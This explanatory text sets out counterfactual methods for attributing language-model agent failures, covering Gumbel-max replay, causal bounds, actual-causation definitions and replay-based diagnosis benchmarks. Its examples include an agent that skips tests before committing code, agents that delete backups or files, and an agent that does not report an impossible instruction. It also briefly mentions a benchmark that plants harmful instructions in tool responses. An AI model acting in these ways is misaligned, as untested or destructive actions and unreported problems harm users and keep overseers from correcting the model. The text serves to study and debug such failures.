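Suppose the coding agent's untested commit breaks a payment system, and an investigator has to find out whether the agent skipped the tests because it had written "time is short". With the invented rates used earlier, the agent skips the tests in 62% of rollouts that keep the sentence and 48% of those that replace it with a different thought. The sentence therefore makes the agent more likely to skip the tests, but it may not have caused the agent to skip them this time.

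Philosophers distinguish type causation, as in "smoking causes lung cancer," from actual causation, as in the claim that smoking gave David cancer last year (Halpern, 2015, *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality*). A developer who wants to train a more careful agent needs to know the general effect of a step, while an investigator who has to say what went wrong needs to know its effect in that particular case. Oberst and Sontag (2019), in *Counterfactual Off-Policy Evaluation with Gumbel-Max Structural Causal Models*, give the example of medical malpractice, where establishing fault means showing that the injury would not have happened "but for" the breach of care.

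Resampling can't show whether a step caused one particular action, because every rollout makes new random draws. The run under investigation had its own draws, and the agent's decision to skip the tests is evidence about what they were. With those draws, the agent might have skipped the tests whatever it had written.

*Counterfactual Analysis in Dynamic Latent-State Models* (Haugh and Singal, 2022) describes a similar problem in court. A woman has died of breast cancer after her insurer wrongly refused to pay for scans, and the court must decide whether the scans would have saved her. If she died immediately after the refusal, her cancer was probably more aggressive than if she had died two years later, so scans would have been less likely to help. An average over all patients leaves out that evidence.

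### Replaying a run with the same random draws

Pearl's method for answering a counterfactual question has three steps, which he calls abduction, action and prediction. For the untested commit, the investigator would:

1. Infer the random draws from what the agent wrote and did.
2. Replace "time is short" with a different thought.
3. Recompute everything after it with the draws from step 1, and check whether the agent still skips the tests.

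Two research groups worked out how to do this for language models at about the same time: Chatzi, Corvelo Benz and colleagues (2024), in *Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models*, and Ravfogel, Svete and colleagues (2024), in *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models*. Both use the Gumbel-max construction, which separates the model's probabilities from the chance in the sampling. At each position, the sampler picks the token t with the largest value of

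log pₜ + Gₜ, where Gₜ = −log(−log Rₜ).

Here pₜ is the model's probability for token t, and Rₜ is a random number between 0 and 1, drawn separately for every token in the vocabulary. The values Gₜ follow a Gumbel distribution, so the sampler picks each token t with probability pₜ. All the randomness is in the Gₜ values, so an experimenter can hold them fixed while changing the text.

Suppose the agent chooses between just two tokens, "skip" and "run", right after the sentence, and the draws were 0.30 for "skip" and 0.50 for "run".

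| Text before the choice | Score of "skip" | Score of "run" | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Time is short" | log 0.62 + 0.30 = −0.18 | log 0.38 + 0.50 = −0.47 | Skip |
| A different thought | log 0.48 + 0.30 = −0.43 | log 0.52 + 0.50 = −0.15 | Run |

With these draws, the agent would have run the tests if it hadn't written "time is short".

An operator who saved the state of the random number generator can reproduce the draws exactly, as Chatzi and colleagues do. Ordinary logs contain only the text, so Ravfogel and colleagues infer draws that could have produced it. For each token in the log, they draw a plausible winning score, draw lower scores for the other tokens, and subtract each token's log probability from its score to get the G's. Many sets of draws fit the same text, so the investigator repeats the procedure many times and reports how often the action changes.

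We can calculate that share in the two-token example. The agent skips the tests whenever G_skip − G_run exceeds log(p_run / p_skip). After "time is short", this threshold is −0.49, and 62% of draws exceed it. After a different thought, it is 0.08, and 48% exceed it. Of every 62 draws that could have led to the actual commit, 14 lie between the two thresholds, so the probability that the sentence made the difference is 14/62, or about 23%.

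A real trace is much longer, and a small edit can change much of what follows. Chatzi and colleagues had a model write a story about a Captain Lyra, changed her name to Maeve in the opening sentence, and had the model generate the rest again with the same random draws. The new story matched the old one for about a sentence and a half, then moved towards a happy ending instead of the original sad one. Each draw is also tied to a position in the text, so if the new version takes one more token to say the same thing, every later draw falls on a different word.

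*Abstract Counterfactuals for Language Model Agents* (2025) points out that replaying also always makes the token the model first sampled more likely, and proposes a more abstract comparison for agents. If an agent picked option "B" from a menu and an edit reordered the menu, the replay would still favour "B", even though "B" now stood for a different action. Ravfogel and colleagues modified a model so that it would place the Louvre in Rome, then replayed 75 sentences that had placed it in Paris. 45.4% of the replays still placed the Louvre in Paris. The modification may have been too weak, but draws inferred from a sentence about Paris would favour "Paris" in any case.

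### Three samplers with the same probabilities

The 23% also depends on the Gumbel-max formula. Other samplers would give the agent the same probabilities but lead to different answers.

One alternative sampler uses unrelated draws for each possible text, so what the agent does after "time is short" is independent of what it would have done after a different thought. Another draws a single number R between 0 and 1. After "time is short" the agent skips the tests if R is below 0.62, and after a different thought it skips them if R is above 0.52. This rule is contrived, but it produces the right rates. The table shows what the agent would do in 100 typical sets of draws under each sampler.

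| | Gumbel-max | Unrelated draws | Reversed scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skips with or without the sentence | 48 | 30 | 10 |
| Skips only with the sentence | 14 | 32 | 52 |
| Skips only without the sentence | 0 | 18 | 38 |
| Runs the tests either way | 38 | 20 | 0 |
| Chance that the sentence made the difference | 23% | 52% | 84% |

An experiment on the model's output probabilities shows only that the agent skips the tests in 62 cases with the sentence and 48 without it. Those totals are the same in every column, so no number of rollouts can show which column is right. An investigator assumes the middle column, perhaps without noticing, when reasoning that there is a 52% chance the sentence was to blame because the agent runs the tests 52% of the time without it.

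This question is easier to answer for a language model than for a patient, because people wrote the sampler and can look up how it works. If the operator also logged the random state, the investigator could work out what that program would have done if the step had been different. But two companies could run the same model with different samplers and reach opposite verdicts on the same trace. It would be odd if the agent's reason for skipping the tests depended on a programmer's choice between two equivalent ways of drawing a random token.

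Supporters of Gumbel-max argue that it is the most natural choice. Oberst and Sontag show that it has a property they call counterfactual stability, which means the outcome can change only to one that has become more likely relative to the original. In an example from Chatzi and colleagues, a model gives token A a probability of 0.6 and token B 0.4, and picks A. If an edit changes the probabilities to 0.7 and 0.3, a stable sampler must still pick A. Ravfogel and colleagues add an argument from the psychologist Louis Thurstone's theory of choice, in which a person adds random noise to the value of each option and picks the option with the highest total. When there are more than two options and the noise for each is drawn independently from the same distribution, only Gumbel noise reproduces a language model's probabilities.

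That argument justifies Gumbel-max only for those who already accept that Thurstone's theory describes the sampler. Haugh and Singal show that other mechanisms are also stable, and that stability can permit strange results. In their example, a treatment leaves the chance of a bad outcome at 20%, lowers the chance of a middling one from 30% to 20%, and raises the chance of the best from 50% to 60%. Under stability, an untreated patient with a middling outcome could still have had a bad one if treated, even if doctors know that the treatment never makes anyone worse. Lorberbom and Maddison (2021), in *Learning Generalized Gumbel-max Causal Mechanisms*, would instead choose the mechanism that gives the least variable estimates, but low variance doesn't make a mechanism more likely to be true.

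Chatzi and colleagues found that Gumbel-max replays stayed closer to the original text than replays with a sampler that lacks stability. Stability is meant to keep the replay close, so this result doesn't show that Gumbel-max is correct. *Gumbel Machine* (2026), which uses recovered noise to generate alternative versions of students' writing, even makes similarity to the original an adjustable setting.

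### Bounds that hold for every sampler

An investigator who doesn't want to choose a sampler can still work out a range. Tian and Pearl (2013), in *Probabilities of Causation*, define the probability of necessity as

PN = P(y′_x′ | x, y),

the probability that the outcome would not have happened without x, given that both x and the outcome y did happen. Here x is writing "time is short" and y is skipping the tests. Let p₁ be the rate of skipping with the sentence and p₀ the rate without it.

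For the lower bound, imagine 100 sets of draws. The agent skips the tests in 62 of them with the sentence and in 48 without it. Even if all 48 are among the 62, in the other 14 the agent skips the tests only because of the sentence. PN is therefore at least 14/62, or about 23%.

For the upper bound, the agent runs the tests in 52 of the 100 sets when the sentence is absent. At most, all 52 are among the 62 in which it skips them when the sentence is present. PN is therefore at most 52/62, or 84%. In general,

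max(0, p₁ − p₀) / p₁ ≤ PN ≤ min(p₁, 1 − p₀) / p₁.

The formula requires that nothing confounds the sentence and the action, and resampling from identical earlier text guarantees this. The Gumbel-max and reversed-scale samplers reach the two ends of the range, so narrowing it takes an assumption beyond these rates.

The usual assumption is monotonicity, which here means that writing "time is short" never makes the agent run tests it would otherwise have skipped. The third row of the table must then be zero, and PN is exactly 23%. For a choice between two tokens, stability implies monotonicity, which is why Gumbel-max gave the same figure. Monotonicity is a strong assumption for a long trace, because with some draws "time is short" might lead the agent to write "there would be no time to fix a broken release" and run the tests. Finding such a rollout would make monotonicity doubtful but wouldn't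 refute it, because the agent might have run the tests with those draws anyway.

The bounds are also uncertain because the rates are estimates. With 100 rollouts of each kind, the 95% confidence interval for the lower bound runs from about 0% to 40%.

Larger effects give more useful bounds. In the earlier comparison with "there is plenty of time", the rates were 86% and 32%, which puts PN between 63% and 79%. Tian and Pearl note that courts have often held a defendant responsible when exposure more than doubles the risk. Without confounding, doubling the risk means PN is at least 50%. The 62% and 48% rates differ by a factor of only 1.3, so we can't conclude from them that the sentence more likely than not made the difference. If the agent never skipped the tests when the sentence was absent, PN would be 100% under any sampler.

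Details of the particular run can also narrow the range. Suppose the test server is down in 40% of rollouts, whatever the agent writes, and the agent always skips the tests when it is. Out of 100 rollouts with the sentence, the server works in 60, and the agent skips the tests in 22 of those. Out of 100 without the sentence, the server also works in 60, and the agent skips the tests in 8 of those. If the log shows that the server was down, the sentence made no difference. If the server was working, PN is between 14/22 (64%) and 22/22 (100%). *Bounding Probabilities of Causation with Partial Causal Diagrams* (2026) develops this idea, using whatever is known about the causal structure to tighten Tian and Pearl's bounds.

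### Two reasons for one email

An investigator who asked only what would have happened without a step could reach the wrong verdict, even if they knew all the random draws. The philosopher Donald Davidson argued in *Actions, Reasons, and Causes* (1963) that a person can have a reason to do something and do it, but not for that reason. On his account, the reason someone acted on is the one that caused the action.

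An agent that handles orders might write "the customer asked to hear about delays" and "company rules require us to report delays", then email a customer about a late parcel. If either thought would have been enough to make it send the email, each makes the other redundant, like the two calculations in the office-supplies example. Philosophers call this overdetermination. The agent still sends the email if an experimenter removes just one thought, so under the but-for test neither thought caused it. That result is incomplete, because the agent would have sent nothing if both were removed.

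Now suppose the agent writes only about the customer's request, but would have thought of the rule otherwise. Removing the thought about the request again leaves the email unchanged, because the agent then thinks of the rule instead. But the rule played no part in the agent's original decision. This is called preemption, and it is a real possibility for language models, since the resilience scores in *Thought Branches* showed that models often restate an idea after an experimenter removes it.

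Halpern and Judea Pearl designed a definition of actual cause for such cases. It applies to a model M, the set of equations for the agent, and to background values u, here the prompt and the random draws. With both fixed, everything the agent does is determined. In Halpern's 2015 version, X = x is an actual cause of an outcome φ if it meets three conditions:

- **Both happened.** (M, u) ⊨ (X = x) ∧ φ
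- **Changing X would have prevented the outcome, perhaps with some other variables W held at the values w that they actually had.** (M, u) ⊨ [X ← x′, W ← w] ¬φ, for some alternative value x′ and some choice of W
- **X contains nothing superfluous.** No smaller part of X meets the first two conditions.

The sign ⊨ means that what follows is true in the model, the arrows mark interventions, ∧ means "and", and ¬ means "not". X can stand for several variables at once.

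Let C be 1 if the agent writes about the customer's request, R be 1 if it writes about the rule, and E be 1 if it sends the email. Either thought is enough, so E := max(C, R).

In the overdetermined case, the thought about the request (C) and the thought about the rule (R) are both 1. Setting C to 0 leaves the email (E) at 1, whether or not we hold R at its actual value, so the request alone is not a cause, and the same is true of the rule. Setting both to 0 stops the email, so the two thoughts together are the cause, and each is part of it.

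In the preempted case, the agent writes about the rule only if it hasn't written about the request, so R := 1 − C. In the actual run, C was 1 and R was 0. If we set C to 0 and let R respond, R becomes 1 and the agent still sends the email. But the definition allows us to hold R at its actual value of 0, and then the agent doesn't send the email, so the request was a cause. An experimenter could test this by removing the request and using the repeated resampling described earlier to keep the rule out of the trace. Because the draws are random, the result would be the rate at which the agent still sends the email, and a verdict on the original run would again depend on the sampler.

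### Objections to the definition

Many people would say that the request and the rule each caused the overdetermined email, and that "part of a cause" understates their role. Halpern and Pearl's original definition, in *Causes and Explanations* (2013), also counts each as a cause, because it lets us set other variables to values they never had. If we set R to 0, the email then depends on the request.

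That freedom led to worse problems. In an example Halpern describes, A loads a gun for B, but B never fires, and the prisoner dies because C shoots him. The original definition says A caused the death by loading the gun, because the prisoner's life would have depended on it if B had fired and C had not. Halpern and Pearl revised the definition to exclude this case, and Halpern's 2015 version goes further by allowing other factors to be held only at the values they actually had. He also argues that the newer version better distinguishes two reasons that are each enough from two that are both needed. If the agent sends the email only when it has both reasons, each one counts as a cause by itself.

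A more serious difficulty is that the verdict depends on which variables investigators include. Suppose the agent writes down both reasons, then writes the plan "I'll email, since the customer asked." We could add one variable for a plan based on the request and another for a plan based on the rule, which the agent makes only if it hasn't already planned around the request. If we keep the second plan absent, as it actually was, and remove the request, the agent doesn't send the email. The request is now a cause and the rule is not even part of one, although the agent's text hasn't changed.

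Halpern regards this as a strength because the added variables describe how the outcome came about. In his example, Suzy's rock shatters a bottle just before Billy's would have, and adding a variable for whose rock hits the bottle identifies Suzy's throw as the cause. But anyone can see which rock hit the bottle, whereas an agent's written plan may misreport which reason the agent used. Before adding the two plans to the model, an investigator should check that removing the request changes the plan, that removing the rule doesn't, and that the email follows the plan.

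Under the definition, a step can also count as preventing a danger that the step itself created. Suppose an agent backs up a file and deletes the original only because it has made the backup. If we hold the deletion fixed and remove the backup, the data are lost, so the backup counts as a cause of the data's survival. But if the agent had made no backup, it would have kept the original and the data would have survived anyway. Halpern discusses a case with the same structure, in which an assassin poisons a man's coffee only because a bodyguard has already added the antidote.

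The equations for the backup are the same as those for the preempted email, with "keeps the original" in place of "writes about the rule". So a definition that considers only the equations cannot count the request as a cause without also counting the backup as one. Halpern, drawing on work with Christopher Hitchcock, responds by disregarding hypothetical situations that are less normal than what actually happened. Deleting the only copy of a file is abnormal, while failing to mention a company rule is not. This gives the intuitive answers, but someone has to judge what is normal, and two investigators may disagree. Halpern says he knows of no convincing way to show that any definition is the right one.

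Even a correct verdict about causation may not identify the reason the agent acted on. In a later essay, *Freedom to Act* (1973), Davidson described a climber who wants to be rid of the weight of another man on his rope. The thought so unnerves him that he loosens his grip. His wish causes the other man to fall, but he didn't let go in order to fulfil it. Similarly, the sentence about the customer's request could also contain the customer's email address, and having the address in the recent text could make the agent more likely to call its email tool. The sentence would then be an actual cause of the email even if the request had no influence. An experimenter could test whether the request mattered by replacing the sentence with one that gives the address but leaves out the request.

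## Finding the responsible step in a long run

An investigator often doesn't know which decision to examine. An agent may take dozens of turns before its task fails, each time writing reasoning, calling a tool and reading the result. Researchers use the term "failure attribution" for the search for the step that caused the failure. The interventions are the same as for a single decision, but the experimenter also has to restore the files, databases and services the agent was working on, not just its text.

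### The environment in the graph

For turn t, let Rₜ be the agent's reasoning, Aₜ its action, Eₜ the state of the environment afterwards, and Oₜ the result that the agent gets to read. Y is the outcome, such as whether the final tests pass. A run of three turns then looks like this:

```
R1 --> A1       R2 --> A2       R3 --> A3
       |        ^      |        ^      |
       |        O1     |        O2     |
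       v        |      v        |      v
E0 --> E1 ------+----> E2 ------+----> E3 --> Y
```

The drawing leaves out the arrows within the text. As before, these run from all earlier text, which now includes tool results, to everything the agent writes later. The environment follows its own equation, Eₜ := h(Eₜ₋₁, Aₜ, Vₜ), where Vₜ stands for chance events outside the model, such as a server timing out. In a team of agents, a message from another agent enters at the same place as a tool result, but another model writes it with its own random draws.

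An early thought can affect the outcome by two routes. Suppose that in turn 1 an agent writes "nothing uses this configuration file" and deletes the file. Later turns may go wrong because the agent still believes the sentence, or because the file is gone. *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (Pakhomov and Nijkamp, 2026) points out that editing the text without changing the environment measures only the effect of what the agent reads. To measure the total effect, the experimenter has to rerun the agent from before the deletion. Editing only the text can also create a situation that would never arise, in which the agent remembers keeping a file that is missing from the disk.

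An agent's earlier steps can strongly affect its later ones by changing the environment. Pakhomov and Nijkamp cite *ChainSWE* (2026), a benchmark in which coding agents fix a series of bugs in the same code. The agents fixed 58.9% of the bugs when the researchers reset the code to a correct state before each one, but only 36.5% when the code stayed as earlier repairs had left it.

### Replaying a run from a chosen turn

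The experimenter follows the procedure for editing a single decision, but saves the complete state before every turn. They then restore the state saved before a suspect turn, change one thought, action, message or tool result, and continue the run several times from that point. They compare the success rate with that of control runs that keep the original step, then repeat the comparison at other turns.

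An experimenter can change a tool result by putting a program between the agent and its tools, as *AgentCheck* (2026) does to inject faults. The new text should seem to come from the same source as the original, because the apparent source can affect whether a model corrects an error. In *The Self-Correction Illusion* (2026), models corrected identical wrong claims 23 to 93 percentage points more often when the claims seemed to come from a user, a tool or memory than when they seemed to come from the model's own thoughts.

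In a long run, the success rate of the control runs can depend heavily on the turn they start from. Canale and Soulis (2026), in *ReplayRCA*, studied 62 failed runs by small models in a simulated retailer's back office. They had selected failures from which the agent rarely recovered. When they restarted these runs with the original actions unchanged, the agent succeeded 3.5% of the time from the first irreversible action, such as a refund, and 27.7% of the time from random steps. If they had used a single baseline for the whole run, they would have credited many corrections with successes that the agent could achieve without them.

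The saved state has to include everything that could affect the continuation:

| What to restore | What to do with it |
|---|---|
| Files, databases and running programs | Take a snapshot of the whole machine |
| The clock | Set it to the saved time, so that login tokens and deadlines expire when they should |
| Web pages and outside services | Serve recorded copies |
| Random draws in the tools | Save each generator's position in its sequence |
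| Other agents | Restore their contexts, then let them respond afresh in both sets of runs |

Replaying the other agents' recorded messages instead would leave out any effect that passes through their responses.

A snapshot can leave out information that affects the rest of the run, even if every copy restored from it behaves the same way. Pakhomov and Nijkamp saved 24 states in a test environment whose tools failed at random, restored them, and let a fixed script continue in place of a model. Copies of the same snapshot always agreed with one another, but they differed from the original run in 9 of the 24 states when tools failed 5% of the time, and in 20 when tools failed 20% of the time. The snapshots had not recorded how far the random number generator had advanced. Once the researchers saved that too, all 24 matched. The final grade never changed, so comparing only final grades would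 not have revealed the problem.

This mismatch has little effect on a comparison of average success rates, as long as tools are equally likely to fail in the edited and unedited runs. It does matter when judging what would have happened in the original run.

*Replay Fidelity in LLM Agent Evaluation* (Liu and Lu, 2026) found that many mismatches between a run and its replay are superficial. Liu and Lu re-executed the recorded code of 71 failed runs in AppWorld, a simulation of everyday apps. With the declared settings, 42 runs reproduced every printed output, database change and test verdict. Resetting the random number generator before each interaction raised this to 68. Most of the mismatches that the reset removed came from differences in the text of login tokens, and nearly all of those runs had still ended with the same databases and verdict. However, a live agent might react to the different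 text.

Matching databases were not always enough either. In one case, two reconstructions had the same database contents but different login tokens. After the program logged out, an earlier token could still change a playlist in one reconstruction but not in the other.

If nobody saved the state, an experimenter can often rebuild it by repeating the recorded actions from the start. Canale and Soulis do this before every intervention and check that each result matches the log exactly. If a service can't be rewound, the experimenter can replay its recorded responses until the agent makes a new request. After that, the experimenter needs a simulator, and the conclusion depends on how accurate it is. Emails and payments must be simulated from the start, because repeating them would affect real people.

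When even a simulator is unavailable, the experimenter can still test the next decision. *Beyond Skill Evolution* (2026) holds the recorded run fixed up to a decision, changes only the model's input at that point, and compares the resulting decisions. This can show that a tool result changed what the agent did next, but not that it made the run fail.

### Two culprits in one failed run

Suppose a user asks a coding agent for a script that imports customer records. In turn 3, the agent looks at a few dates such as 03/04/2026 and notes that the month comes first. In turn 7, it writes the code that converts the dates. After turn 10 the final tests fail, because the day comes first. The experimenter replays the run from both turns and gets these invented success rates:

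| Restart at | Original step kept | Step corrected | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turn 3 | 10% | 60% | 50 points |
| Turn 7 | 10% | 70% | 60 points |

Turn 3 is the earliest step whose correction usually rescues the run, but turn 7 is the step with the largest effect. The two rules give different answers because correcting turn 3 works through turn 7. Suppose that when turn 3 is corrected to note the right order, the agent writes correct code at turn 7 in five runs out of six. If runs succeed 70% of the time with correct code and 10% with wrong code, the success rate is 5/6 × 70% + 1/6 × 10% = 60%. Correcting turn 7 also fixes the code in the sixth run, which raises the rate to 70%. A late correction leaves the agent fewer chances to go wrong again, so it can have a larger effect even when the mistake began earlier. A developer who wants to prevent the error should look at turn 3, while an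 operator who wants to rescue the run should change turn 7.

Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, chose the earliest step. If Z is 1 for a failed run and 0 for a successful one, their "decisive error" is at step

t\* = min { t : Z(original run) = 1 and Z(run with the mistake at t corrected) = 0 }.

This definition treats each corrected run as either a success or a failure, but an agent that samples its text may succeed only some of the time. The analyst therefore has to choose how often a correction must succeed to count as a rescue. If the required success rate is 65%, the earliest rescuing step in the example is turn 7. If at least one success in three attempts is enough, even the unedited run, which succeeds 10% of the time, would count as rescued 27% of the time (1 − 0.9³).

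Which step counts as responsible also depends on what the correction may contain. An experimenter can rescue the run by telling the agent in turn 1 that the day comes first, although the agent did nothing wrong in that turn. Zhang and colleagues avoid blaming such a step by considering only steps that contain a mistake. A stricter rule would also limit the correction to what the agent could have known at the time. In turn 3, the correction might be "these dates are ambiguous, so I'll look at more rows".

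The same split occurs in one of Canale and Soulis's runs, where an agent had to compensate a customer for late deliveries and failed because its email was missing or incomplete. When the researchers replaced the email at step 43 with one proposed by a diagnosing model, all five continuations usually succeeded, compared with one in five after the original email. Making the agent look up a particular order at step 34 led to three successes in five, compared with none after the original action. Looking up a different order at that step led to only one. Five continuations are too few to rank the two steps, but changing either one seems to be a way to rescue the run.

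*Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) has the model redraw a step, lets the run continue, and compares the failure rate with the original failed run. This comparison makes early steps look responsible even when they had no effect on the outcome. If the agent gets turn 7 wrong in only 30% of runs, restarting at turn 2 avoids the mistake 70% of the time, whatever happened in turn 2. Shah blames the latest step at which redrawing still lowers the failure rate, which is one way around the problem. The control runs in the procedure above address it more directly because they also redraw turn 7, so turn 2 shows no effect if it didn't contribute to the mistake.

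Some failures need two mistakes. If an agent deletes a backup in turn 3 and overwrites the original in turn 7, correcting either turn saves the data, and each seems to deserve all the blame. Shah divides it using the Shapley value, a rule from game theory that averages what each step adds over every order in which the steps could be added. For two steps,

φ₃ = ½ × [v(3) − v(none)] + ½ × [v(3, 7) − v(7)],

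where v is the failure rate when the listed steps stay as they were and the model redraws the others. If a redrawn step goes wrong 30% of the time, φ₃ = ½ × (0.30 − 0.09) + ½ × (1 − 0.30) = 0.455, and turn 7 gets the same share. In a synthetic test whose known total matches these figures, Shah's program estimated 0.44 and 0.45. Shah validated the method only on synthetic models, so its accuracy on real agents is unknown.

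### Imagined and executed counterfactuals

Zhang and colleagues defined the decisive error by an intervention, but they didn't carry one out. Their benchmark, Who&When, contains 184 failures from 127 systems of cooperating agents. Three experts spent 84 hours reading the logs and judging which step was decisive, and were unsure about 15% to 30% of their labels. The researchers then tested whether language models could find the same steps. With GPT-4o, the best method for naming the responsible agent was right 53.5% of the time, compared with about 21% for random guessing. The best method for naming the step was right 14.2% of the time, compared with about 12% for random guessing.

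These scores are old, and the labels are doubtful. Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *DoVer*, reviewed 29 of the cases and considered 14 of the labels uncertain. In seven cases they found no clear error at the labelled step. GPT-5 agreed with the label in 53% of the clear cases and 7% of the uncertain ones.

High scores on such benchmarks can also mislead. Canale and Soulis cite Ramesh Arvind Naagarajan and Stefan Streif (2026), who found that always naming the last step as the responsible one is correct 67% to 96% of the time on existing benchmarks. This method does little better than chance on failures where replay can confirm the decisive step.

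Counting labels across many runs brings back the problems of correlation. Pakhomov and Nijkamp examined a safety benchmark in which attackers plant harmful instructions where an agent will read them. Responses from online services carried the instructions in 84.9% of the successful attacks that the researchers could classify, but the benchmark's designers had put the instructions there in 84.6% of the classified tasks. The high share of successful attacks therefore mostly reflects where the designers put the instructions, and doesn't show that services are especially dangerous.

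Several methods ask a model to predict the counterfactual. *Abduct, Act, Predict* (West, Weng and colleagues, 2025) guides a model through a version of Pearl's three steps, but the model only reasons about what a correction would have done. *TRAJDEBUG* (2026) has a model look for the error without which the run could have succeeded, and tells it to prefer the earliest of similar candidates. These answers are untested predictions, but they can help in choosing where to intervene.

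DoVer runs the counterfactual. A model reads the log and proposes a faulty step, and the system restores the run to that step, edits an instruction or plan there, and continues from it three times. Ma and colleagues had to collect new failures because the published Who&When logs contained too little information to restart the agents. The edited runs succeeded 17.6% of the time on Who&When's questions, 27.5% on a set of easier questions, and 49.0% on maths problems with a different agent system.

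DoVer counts a diagnosis as validated if at least two of the three runs succeed, but does not compare them with unedited reruns. If the agent would recover by itself 10% of the time, about 3% of useless edits would pass this test. At the 27.7% recovery rate that Canale and Soulis measured for other agents, 19% would pass. DoVer validated between 15% and 35% of its diagnoses, depending on the questions, so spontaneous recovery could account for some of these validations.

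A failed edit is also weak evidence that the step did not cause the run to fail. Ma and colleagues count a diagnosis as refuted if the agent follows the edit but makes little progress. In one case, the edit told an agent to open a file it had already opened, so the edit's failure shows only that this repair was useless.

*AgenTracer* (2025) corrected steps in failed runs and injected faults into successful ones. These interventions produced more than 2,000 runs with a labelled error, which it used to train a small model to find such errors. An injected fault has a known location, but it may be easier to spot than a mistake the agent would make by itself.

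ReplayRCA is the most careful recent test of diagnosis by replay. Each of 13 models read the 62 failed runs and proposed one replacement action per run. The researchers executed the replacement and let the original agent continue from there five times. The score was the success rate of these continuations minus that of five runs with the original action. Grok 4.7 scored highest, with an improvement of 51.3 percentage points (95% interval 40 to 63). No difference between any two models was statistically significant after correction for the number of comparisons, and there were five runs that no model repaired.

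These diagnoses began as imagined counterfactuals, and many were good. Replacing the step that most other models had chosen improved success by 48.1 points, compared with 30.5 for other steps. Always changing the last step worked less well than on the older benchmarks. When the researchers made GPT-6.1 Sol do this in every run, its improvement fell from 45.2 to 28.1 points. Replacing the last step can fix a run whose only fault is there, but it can't undo an earlier mistake that has irreversibly changed the environment.

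### How ToolAnchor chooses a turn

Failure attribution can also help to train agents. In *ToolAnchor*, Liu, Bi and colleagues (2026) gave tools for examining images to a research agent that had learned to search the web, but it kept relying on text searches. They looked for turns in its failed runs where a different decision would have led it to use its tools better.

In ToolAnchor, a stronger "teacher" model, Gemini 2.5 Pro or GPT-5, reads the whole failed run and picks one turn by imagining counterfactuals. It is instructed to prefer a turn that influences many later steps, could change the run's course, involves a strategic choice such as which tool to use, and seems most likely to have changed the outcome if the agent had decided differently.

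The teacher then writes a new thought and action for that turn. It sees only the earlier turns and not the correct answer, so it can't leak later information to the agent. The environment executes the new action, and the original agent makes three attempts to finish the task from there. The researchers keep the correction if at least one attempt succeeds and another model judges that the correction contributed to the success. About 34% of corrections passed the first check and 32% passed both.

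ToolAnchor re-runs the agent to check that it can succeed after the correction, but this doesn't show that the correction was responsible. In a preliminary test on 100 failed text searches and 100 failed visual ones, the agent resumed without any correction and succeeded 4% of the time on text searches and 11% on visual ones. If every run had those chances, three attempts would produce at least one success for 12% of text searches and 30% of visual ones. The real figures are probably lower, because some failed runs are much easier to rescue than others. Still, many of the corrections ToolAnchor kept may not have been needed, and the second check can't settle this because the judge only reads the run.

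The preliminary test gives better evidence that the corrections help on average. With Gemini's corrections, success rose from 4% to 9% on text searches and from 11% to 23% on visual ones. With GPT-5's, it rose to 6% on text searches and 17% on visual ones. Only the increase from 11% to 23% is more than twice its standard error, if we treat the samples as independent.

Liu and colleagues also tested the teacher's choice of turn by re-running 200 tasks from each of two datasets. Changing the chosen turn rescued more runs than changing a random turn, the first wrong turn or the last wrong turn. This supports the selection rule in general, but ToolAnchor doesn't try the other turns in a particular run, so it can't show that the chosen turn had the largest effect in that run.

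### A wrong decision or wrong information

Replay may identify turn 7 without showing whether the agent reasoned badly there or reasoned sensibly from bad information. To find out, the experimenter restores the state before turn 7 and has the agent redo that turn many times, first with the information it originally had and then with the information corrected. In the date example, the invented results might follow one of three patterns:

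| What the agent is given in turn 7 | Correct code, pattern A | Correct code, pattern B | Correct code, pattern C |
|---|---|---|---|
| The wrong note from turn 3 | 0% | 80% | 5% |
| A corrected note | 83% | 85% | 10% |

In pattern A, the fault lies in the input to turn 7. In pattern B, the agent usually checks the dates for itself and writes correct code despite the wrong note, so the original error was a slip in its reasoning. In pattern C, the agent rarely writes correct code even with the right note, which suggests that it lacks the ability or the tools.

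Ma and colleagues found a fault of the third kind in DoVer's failures. They had told a web-browsing agent to go straight to the bottom of an article, but it had no tool for doing so and scrolled down only one page. Better instructions couldn't help without that tool. After they added it and improved the agent's handling of PDF files, DoVer's edits solved three cases it had previously failed to settle.

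*Beyond Skill Evolution* sorts faults in information into missing, degraded, buried and polluted. An experimenter can test for missing information by adding it, and for buried information by moving it somewhere more prominent without changing the words. Researchers can check that such a test works by trying it on runs where they already know the answer. *When Agentic Executions Fail* (2026) provides 275 controlled runs, most with a deliberate fault such as a corrupted tool result, along with fault-free runs on the same inputs.

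Sometimes both the decision and the information are at fault. In one Who&When run that Ma and colleagues describe, a coordinating agent told the browsing agent to click a control that didn't exist. The browsing agent didn't report the problem and clicked something unrelated. Replaying the run with a valid instruction, and separately with an honest report, could show whether each change would have made the run succeed. If either would have, deciding who was at fault depends on whether the browsing agent should have reported an impossible instruction.

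An agent may also lack information because of its own earlier decision. In 17 of Canale and Soulis's 33 failures on tasks with images, the agent never opened an attachment. Its later actions may have been reasonable given what it had read, but it had chosen not to open the attachment. An investigator who finds bad information should therefore go back to the turn that produced it and repeat the test there. In the date example, the investigator would trace the error from the code in turn 7 to the note in turn 3, and then to a tool result that showed only a few ambiguous dates. Showing the agent an unambiguous date such as 25/04/2026 would probably have prevented the error, but the agent could also have asked for more rows.

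## Checking that the test measures dependence

An edit can change an agent's action, and a replay of a failed run can succeed, for reasons unrelated to the step being tested. The edited text may be unusual input for the model, or the program that records the outcome may record it incorrectly. To find such faults, experimenters add controls, which are extra runs whose results they can predict.

### Five controls

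In the invented figures used earlier, replacing "time is short" with "there is plenty of time" and regenerating the rest lowered the rate of untested commits from 86% to 32%. Any of the following checks could undermine that result.

| Control | For the coding agent | What an unexpected result would reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Placebo edit | Write "there isn't much time" | Rewriting the sentence changes the action even when the meaning stays the same |
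| Random-position edit | Rewrite a sentence elsewhere in the trace | Disturbing the trace anywhere changes the action |
| Positive control | Replace the plan to skip the tests with a plan to run them | The experiment can't detect an effect that is almost certainly there |
| Edit after the action | Rewrite a sentence the agent wrote after the commit | The recording or labelling of outcomes is faulty |
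| Second judge | Have another model or a person label the same outcomes | The result depends on who labels them |

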